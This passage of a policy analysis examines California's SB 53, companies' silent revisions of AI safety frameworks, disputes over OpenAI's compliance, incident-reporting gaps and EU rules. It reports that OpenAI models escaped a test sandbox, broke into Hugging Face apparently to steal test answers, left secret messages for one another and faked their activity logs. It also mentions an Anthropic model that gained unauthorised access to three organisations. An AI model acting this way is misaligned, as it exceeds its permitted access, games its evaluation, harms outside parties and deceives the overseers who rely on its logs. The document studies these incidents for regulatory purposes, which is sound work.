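A company can also weaken a framework after publishing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studied how often companies' explanations of their updates would have alerted readers to such changes. Zhu collected 43 versions of frameworks from twelve developers, dating from Anthropic's first policy in 2023 to mid-2026. Seven of the developers had published more than one numbered or dated version.

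Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments, old and new. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would happen as a result. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

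For eight of the twelve updates, the company had published an explanation. These updates contained 392 material changes.

| What a reader could learn from the company's explanation | Number of changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What changed and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| That something of this kind had changed, but not how | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's main figure, that 64% of material changes were "silent", combines the last two rows. The other four updates, all from xAI, contained another 88 material changes, and xAI published no explanation for any of them.

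Google DeepMind's revision of its framework shows how a vague explanation can mislead. The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened", but one threshold became less specific. The old version covered AI that greatly accelerated research compared with 2020–2024, and gave a doubling of speed as an example. The new version dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates".

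Among changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and including those lowers the share to about 48%. But companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. They made 70% of the weakenings silently, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

The silent share was 60% in updates before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. Among changes to existing commitments, the share that weakened them fell from 78% to 72%. There were too few updates to infer much about the law's effect from either difference. SB 53 requires companies only to justify material changes, which they can do in general terms without listing what they changed.

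The exact percentages depend on judgment. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputed cases, and the other coders were all versions of Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the study. The coders often disagreed about whether an explanation was clear or vague, but much less often about whether it mentioned the change. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64%. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers them to 20% and 49%. Zhu doesn't claim that companies hid the changes on purpose, since the people who write these explanations may describe only the main themes of an update.

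### Anthropic's framework before and after the law

Anthropic made its largest revision after SB 53 took effect, when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Of the 69 commitments that Zhu traced from the old version, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56, strengthened four, and left nine materially unchanged. It also added 26 new commitments.

In its announcement, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but it didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its security audit commitments to a separate compliance document without telling readers where they had gone.

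The timing fits the theory that legal penalties lead companies to promise less, but it is weak evidence. Anthropic had already weakened, removed or relocated 47 of 73 commitments between versions 1.0 and 2.0, before the law existed. Anthropic also had more to give up than its competitors, since it had the highest score in the 2025 assessment.

The separate compliance document has a clearer link to the law. Anthropic first published it in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, and its wording on revisions closely follows the statute. The document includes a list of changes, which SB 53 doesn't require. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the list.

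### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its framework came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety report, treated the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity, a first for the company. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests.

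Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating triggers protections that include tighter security, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and misalignment safeguards, which protect against the model behaving deceptively when OpenAI uses it heavily for its own research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards.

The dispute was over what triggers them. The Midas Project says a High rating in cybersecurity is enough. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's reply that the model must have high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system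 card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI published its clarification alongside the model whose release the safeguards were supposed to govern. A company that can settle an ambiguity this way can wait for the test results and then choose the reading that suits it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether they should do the same with a framework.

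Even on OpenAI's reading, the public evidence about autonomy was incomplete. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had treated its uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason to add safeguards, but not its uncertainty about autonomy.

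The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston's view that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, because they had worked independently for days. These models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the breach doesn't settle what that model could do in February.

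Critics also argued that the newer models had reached "Critical", the highest rating, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but thought the point was open to dispute, because the threshold refers to finding unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". In August OpenAI rated its next model, Astra, Critical and paused some internal work on it until it could improve security. This is some evidence that a company's own framework can restrain it, though OpenAI might have paused the work without SB 53.

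### What the attorney general did

In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The suit centres on the July breach. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

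The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state may still think OpenAI violated SB 53, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. A company's safety promises can therefore have legal consequences under laws other than the one written to enforce them. But because the suit focuses on the breach, the court may never decide what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

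### A second complaint and a second document

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The company said it would give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

By mid-September OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini reports that the system cards for these models didn't mention the tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. The group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

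OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and the dispute would then depend on whether it had promised to publish them. Even so, this complaint is much easier to check than the February one, because anyone can look for a tier in a system card. If OpenAI had promised only to assess risks "as appropriate", the Midas Project would have had little basis for a complaint.

Having two documents also makes it unclear which promises California can enforce. OpenAI told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. If only the newer document is binding, a company could put its more demanding promises in a voluntary policy and break them without risking a fine under SB 53. But the statute defines a framework as the company's documented procedures for managing catastrophic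 risk, so a court could decide that the older policy counts too, whatever OpenAI calls it.

### The case for collecting evidence first

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to learn what later laws should require. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that the state can check. Ziosi and colleagues say that further measures should follow the law and that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. One member of the report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI.

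The OpenAI disputes partly support this argument. Outsiders compared the company's releases with its published promises and found specific discrepancies for it to explain. Lawmakers also learned that frameworks can be ambiguous and that companies may keep more than one. A detailed 2025 statute might have written the wrong tests into law.

Checking whether companies follow their plans is the weaker half of SB 53's design. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned after the veto of SB 1047. It called third-party risk assessments "essential", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to hire any. The state can investigate after something goes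 wrong, but that may be slow. The state's November complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

### Third-party compliance reviews

One remedy is to have an independent reviewer with access to a company's internal records check whether the company followed its framework. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, a reviewer could have found out which safeguards OpenAI was using and how strong its evidence on autonomy was. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028.

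However, a reviewer can't fix a weak framework. A company that promised only to "consider" a safeguard would pass. Reviews alone could even encourage vague promises, because they would make precise ones riskier to break and change little for vague ones. Companies might also keep the results private, as some clients did in New York City after paying for hiring audits.

Reviewers also need to know what a company used to promise. Zhu warns that an auditor who reads only the current framework will accept every unannounced change as the new baseline, and proposes that companies list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A marked-up copy showing every edit would meet this requirement and take almost no work to produce. Anthropic's marked-up copy of the update from version 3.0 to 3.1 showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left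 two of them unclear or unmentioned. In the EU, companies that sign the AI Act's code of practice must send each update to the European AI Office within five business days, so the office can already compare versions itself.

Lawmakers could also set minimum contents for a framework, starting with practices that at least one company has already adopted. That would make it harder for companies to escape a review by promising little. But it might discourage them from volunteering new commitments if they expected each one to become compulsory.

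## Incident reporting and the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face

SB 53 lets each company write its own safety plan, but the legislature wrote the list of incidents that every frontier developer must report. The first major test of that list came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach because it fell outside the list, which legislators had narrowed before passing the law. OpenAI had not relabelled or moved anything to escape the duty to report.

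### What developers must report

Mandatory reporting is meant to give governments information they lack. AI companies know much more than governments about what can go wrong with their models, and they may be reluctant to share it, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

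The law defines four categories of critical safety incident, and legislators narrowed three of them in the two months before the bill passed. The table compares the July 2025 bill, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), with the final law, as summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

| Type of incident | July 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
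| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (its parameters) without permission | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Reportable if it causes harm | The same |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property rights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
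| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always reportable | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says the change limits some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". It lists this among several amendments that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with Governor Newsom's administration and other interested parties, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He didn't say who had asked for the narrower definition. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious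 injuries in the July version to more than 50 in the final law.

Under the narrower list, if a foreign government copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. By then the thief might have been using the model for months. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the government would hear about mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage anyway, so reports limited to such events would add little.

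### The breach

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined them to an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

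### Whether the breach was reportable

Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so Arnold and Llerena rule out the three categories that require serious harm. That leaves the fourth category, deception of the developer, and the breach had to meet all three of its elements.

The first requirement is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that this was arguable. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they might simply have used every means available, and public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

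The evidence became much stronger in late August, when two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use such logs to monitor their models, so faking them looks like the kind of deception the law describes. A company could still argue that deception requires an intention to mislead, and that nobody has shown that a model has one.

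The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The narrow reading is also more practical. It still spares researchers who deliberately tempt a model to lie from having to report every lie. An exception for every evaluation would exempt some of a developer's riskiest work, since developers often remove safeguards for tests.

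The hardest element to satisfy is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met this requirement, because a limited theft of data is far less severe than mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. They add that autonomous hacking ability raises the potential consequences of a model's actions, but that most improvements in AI do too.

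Whether the breach is reportable depends largely on what "demonstrates" means. The breach doesn't qualify if the incident itself must have come close to a catastrophe, but the case for reporting is much stronger if the incident only has to show that a catastrophe is more likely than people had thought. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both.

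A developer that is unsure about each element can easily conclude that it has nothing to report. If its lawyers estimate the chances of meeting the three elements at 80%, 80% and 40%, and treat them as independent, the chance of meeting all three is about 26%. It may also take an investigation to find the facts that would settle the question. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to know these facts before it reports, even though reporting is meant to uncover them.

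The July 2025 wording would have made it much harder to conclude that the breach was exempt. The deception category did not yet require catastrophic risk, so the faked logs might have been enough to require a report. The loss-of-control category included damage to "rights in money or property", which might have covered Hugging Face's losses.

### The state's conclusion

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. Even with that evidence, the state could have reached the same conclusion because of the catastrophic-risk element.

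A spokesperson for the office defended the narrow reporting duty, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, because an office that received a report about every stolen password would struggle to find the serious cases. But a law could exclude routine intrusions and still cover a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks another company.

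Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, or reveal a failure of safety measures. They think this wider duty would be manageable because each report takes little work. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

Because the required report is so short, the state would probably have learned less from it than OpenAI told the public voluntarily. OpenAI described the breach on its website, and a spokesperson said it had also contacted law enforcement and other authorities. It then gave METR and Redwood six days of on-site access. But OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities as early as May, and the researchers agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. *Embedded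 Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the investigators couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The gap in the law therefore matters most when a company doesn't disclose an incident. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking, and SB 53 didn't cover it or the Hugging Face breach.

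Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI sent a notice when a model had bypassed an organisation's security controls, might have disrupted an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. This threshold is much lower than SB 53's, and it shows that a developer can apply a broader test in practice. But as long as disclosure is voluntary, a company that reveals an incident attracts more scrutiny than one that hides it. New York employers with poor audit results had a similar reason to stay silent.

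OpenAI didn't need avoision to stay outside the reporting duty. Industry had influenced the outcome earlier, when legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition from trade groups. The same definition now applies in New York and Illinois. OpenAI has since asked California for a stronger law.

### Reporting in the European Union

European law produced a different result. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act. OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office.

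The AI Office could also ask developers for more information. It sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says these requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

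Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable in the EU, and legal experts already disagree about whether the Act covers the two summer incidents. Its wording leaves room for at least two arguments that an incident need not be reported.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, as California's mostly does. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An escape might not qualify if the model was caught before it did any damage. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all. The EU's code of practice is broader for the companies that sign it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the code includes serious cybersecurity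 breaches and applies throughout a model's life, even if the developer never releases it.

The Act's coverage of unreleased models is also uncertain. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a developer has "placed on the market". Kwon and Casper argue that this includes most models a company uses in its own operations, because an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a working system and puts that system into service. But the Act exempts research and testing before that point. If a model still in testing caused the next breach, and its developer had neither released it nor put it into service, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report the breach.

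### The attorney general's investigation

California eventually sought details of the breach by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, and around the start of October his office subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the security of its models and the risks they pose. The lawsuit he filed in November arose from the same breach.

A subpoena can produce far more detail than an incident report under SB 53 if the company answers it fully. But the attorney general must first learn that something happened. In this case he knew because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both announced the breach.

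Employees could tell the state about incidents that a company keeps quiet. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The September 2025 amendments removed contractors from this protection, and it doesn't cover conversations with outside evaluators.

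Those conversations can be risky for employees. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood during the review of the breach. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies.

### Models that only their developer uses

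One of the models in the breach was unreleased, which exposed a wider gap in the law. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so some duties don't apply while a company keeps the model to itself. The table shows how a large developer's main duties apply to an unreleased model.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it cover a model that only the developer uses? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes, and the framework must address risks from internal use |
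| Publish a transparency report | No, this duty begins when the developer releases the model |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, if the incident fits one of the four categories |
| Send the state summaries of internal risk assessments | Yes, but the summaries are confidential |

The summaries are the state's only regular source of information about internal use. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the emergency office's page on the law, a large developer must send a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The developer doesn't have to list its unreleased models, describe what they do, or provide the test results behind its conclusions.

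The July 2025 bill would have made developers publish these assessments. The final law keeps the summaries out of public records and restricts access within the emergency office to staff who need them. The office may pass incident reports and employees' reports to other parts of government, but the committee's September analysis doesn't list the summaries among the documents the office can share. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions in state laws because the federal government would need this information if an internal model threatened national security.

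They also see a perverse incentive in any law that makes companies report their risk assessments but sets no minimum for them, because a company can reduce what it has to report by assessing less. SB 53 limits this only as far as the developer's own framework commits it to thorough assessments.

Internal use can be riskier than public use in some ways. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which will comply with any request. Companies may also let a model read private code, change experimental software or start training runs. Because the users are employees, keeping a model internal reduces the risk that an outsider will use it to build a weapon, but it does much less to reduce the risk that the model itself will misbehave.

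Kwon and Casper compare the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and a proposed federal law, and find three gaps in how these measures treat internal use.

The scope of the duties is often unclear. California and New York require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. It could refer to many users, long hours of use or heavy reliance on the results. The proposed federal law would ban a company from releasing a model that didn't meet its requirements, but the ban wouldn't affect a model the company never released.

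Internal models can also change faster than the reporting schedule. A company might train a model on its own code every day and keep giving it new tools, without a release that would prompt a new assessment. The developer decides which changes are important enough to disclose. If a model's score on a dangerous task rose by 5% a week, each change might look minor, but after 12 weeks the score would be about 80% higher.

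The third gap is that regulators often don't know what to ask about. When a company releases a model, users, competitors and independent researchers can examine it. An internal model may leave no public trace, so a regulator with the power to demand documents about it may not know they exist. New York's registration system identifies developers but not their internal models. In the EU, developers must send the AI Office a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, the office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety process, plus any incident reports.

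Charnock and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators much the same access to a developer's staff, documents and internal systems as an employee has. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would reveal far more than SB 53's summaries. But a company could withdraw its promise, because it is voluntary.

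### Whether companies keep models internal because of the law

The gap would grow if companies kept more of their best models for internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described employees' fears that some models were too dangerous to release. People at both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal, or even to stop training new ones.

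The reasons they gave concerned safety and control, and there is no evidence that anyone wanted to keep models internal to avoid regulation. Companies also have little reason to do so under SB 53. A developer that doesn't release a model avoids publishing a transparency report but gives up any revenue from selling access. The major developers were already publishing similar reports before the law required them.

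Leakage doesn't require that motive, because even a company that keeps a model internal purely for safety moves its activity to where the law requires less disclosure. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A large developer that used a frontier model for a year without releasing it could comply with SB 53 by following its own framework and sending the state four confidential summaries. The public might not know the model existed unless the developer chose to announce it.

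## Whether a weak first law is strengthened later: California and the European Union

SB 53's narrow incident list and its thin reports on internal use would matter less if California soon improved them. Supporters of step-by-step regulation expect officials and companies to learn from a modest first law, and expect the evidence it produces to build support for a stronger one. But a first law may satisfy the public's demand for action, and companies that have adjusted to it may resist anything stricter.

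### How a partial reform can get stuck

The political scientist Joel Hellman developed the pessimistic view to explain why some countries leaving communism stopped reforming partway. In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) found that the most common obstacles to further reform came from people who had already gained from it. Economists had expected opposition from people whom reform hurt at first, such as workers who lost their jobs.

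Suppose a government frees foreign trade in oil but holds the domestic price at $5 a barrel, while oil sells abroad for $20. A manager who buys at home and sells abroad makes $15 a barrel. The manager supports the first reform but opposes freeing the domestic price, because that would end the profit. A few such winners can organise more easily than the millions of people who share the cost.

Hellman grouped the countries by how far they had liberalised. In 1994 the most thorough reformers produced 83% of their 1989 output on average, and the slowest reformers produced 72%. The two groups in between produced 65% and 57%, and income inequality had risen most in those two groups. Hellman doesn't claim that these comparisons prove cause and effect.

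*The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* (Slantchev, 2005), a later test on 25 countries, supports part of this account. Slantchev found that high unemployment did not threaten reforms, contrary to the older theory that the people who lose from reforms endanger them. But he could not measure the winners' influence directly, because winners often work through personal contacts and informal pressure.

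AI safety laws don't create anything as lucrative as the gap between two oil prices. A developer might still gain from a weak law if it can answer critics by pointing to its compliance, or if its rivals find it harder to comply. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a weak rule on the specialist also raises the generalist's profit. These gains are probably small enough that public pressure could still get the law strengthened.

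If Hellman's theory applies, companies that fought the first law should later cite it as a reason to go no further. If the first law instead makes stronger laws easier to pass, later bills should use what it produced, such as reports, definitions and experienced officials. Timing also matters, because lawmakers who act only after a disaster might have done the same without the earlier law.

### What California rejected in 2024

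Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was much stronger than the law California eventually passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have needed a safety protocol before they began training a model, and would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before releasing it. They would also have had to submit their plans to the attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). CSIS adds that companies renting out computing power would have had to check who their customers were.

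SB 53 kept weaker forms of the safety plan, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It dropped the required safeguards, the audits, the shutdown duty and the duties on computing providers. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53 and bring back several of these ideas. The table draws on her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), and on two early accounts of the bill, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

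| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | AB 1 (introduced December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of covered models | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
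| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside the company |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No provision | State can order a developer to suspend training, use or release |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |

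Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it judged models by their size and cost. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions while ignoring smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also wanted a law based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he accepted the case for acting early, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

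He then appointed a group of experts, whose 2025 report recommended transparency and outside verification. Wiener expanded SB 53 to reflect their work. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said the bill would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law.

SB 53 did little to address the governor's objection about size. According to CSIS, an early version would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. Lawmakers could then have extended the law to cover them. The final version left out this reporting requirement.

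### What the veto cost

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, several supporters of SB 1047 called the veto a mistake. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by "very roughly" two years. Wiener said he believed the bill would have covered the breach.

The two-year estimate is reasonable, at least for audits. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2026, according to the official summary on LegiPlex. The first American audit requirement for these developers is now due to take effect in Illinois on 1 January 2028, two years later.

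The claim about the breach is less certain. Like SB 53, SB 1047 limited reportable incidents to those that increased the risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm, so OpenAI could have argued under either that a limited theft of data did not qualify. An auditor might have found the weak controls around the company's tests before the breach, but the bill required only a yearly audit. Opponents might also have weakened the bill before any audit took place.

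Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stronger bill, a year before he signed SB 53, so SB 53 did not displace it. SB 53 could only have blocked a later attempt at a stronger law. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, but California's new safety proposals in 2026 came from an order by the governor rather than from this annual review. In September, "facing alarm over rogue AI incidents", he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' recommendations appeared on 18 November and included independent oversight, enforceable standards and emergency powers to shut down dangerous models, as Newsroom America's *Leaders Back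 Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported.

### How other states copied California

When one state passes a law, others can copy its text instead of writing their own. This saves legislators work and leaves companies with fewer differences between state laws to deal with. But copying can also spread a mistake. New York and Illinois adopted California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident before the Hugging Face breach showed how limited it was.

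CSIS suggests that California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". New York dropped its ban on releasing high-risk models and a provision covering some models made by distillation, and ended up with a law close to California's. A Massachusetts bill also moved closer to SB 53.

Illinois went further than California by requiring audits, possibly because concern about AI's abilities was growing. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and CSIS says this increased even the Trump administration's interest in safety. The Hugging Face breach can't explain the audit requirement, because Governor Pritzker signed the law on 6 July, ten days before the company disclosed the attack.

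Before the breach, one state had lowered its requirements to match California's and another had set stricter ones. Developers could face a broader reporting duty even if only one of the three states corrected its definition of an incident. If California alone required a report, a company doing business there would have to file one even if the same event remained exempt in New York.

### OpenAI's changing position

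OpenAI's statements are the clearest test of whether companies defend a weak law after it passes. The company opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The second option would have been much easier to meet, because a company could have satisfied California by agreeing to let federal experts test its models, without accepting the rest of the European code.

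By the following summer OpenAI was praising the state laws and calling its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states would pass similar laws that Congress could later adopt for the whole country. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July, Lehane (2026) urged other states to keep to the same core elements and warned of "policy creep". This is close to what Hellman's theory predicts. But the core elements included independent audits, which California didn't require, so OpenAI was not defending SB 53 exactly as it stood.

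Hugging Face disclosed the attack the next day. Five weeks later OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covered conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. This would fit the Hugging Face breach well, but it might not cover a model that deceived its developer or sabotaged safety research without attacking anyone outside the company.

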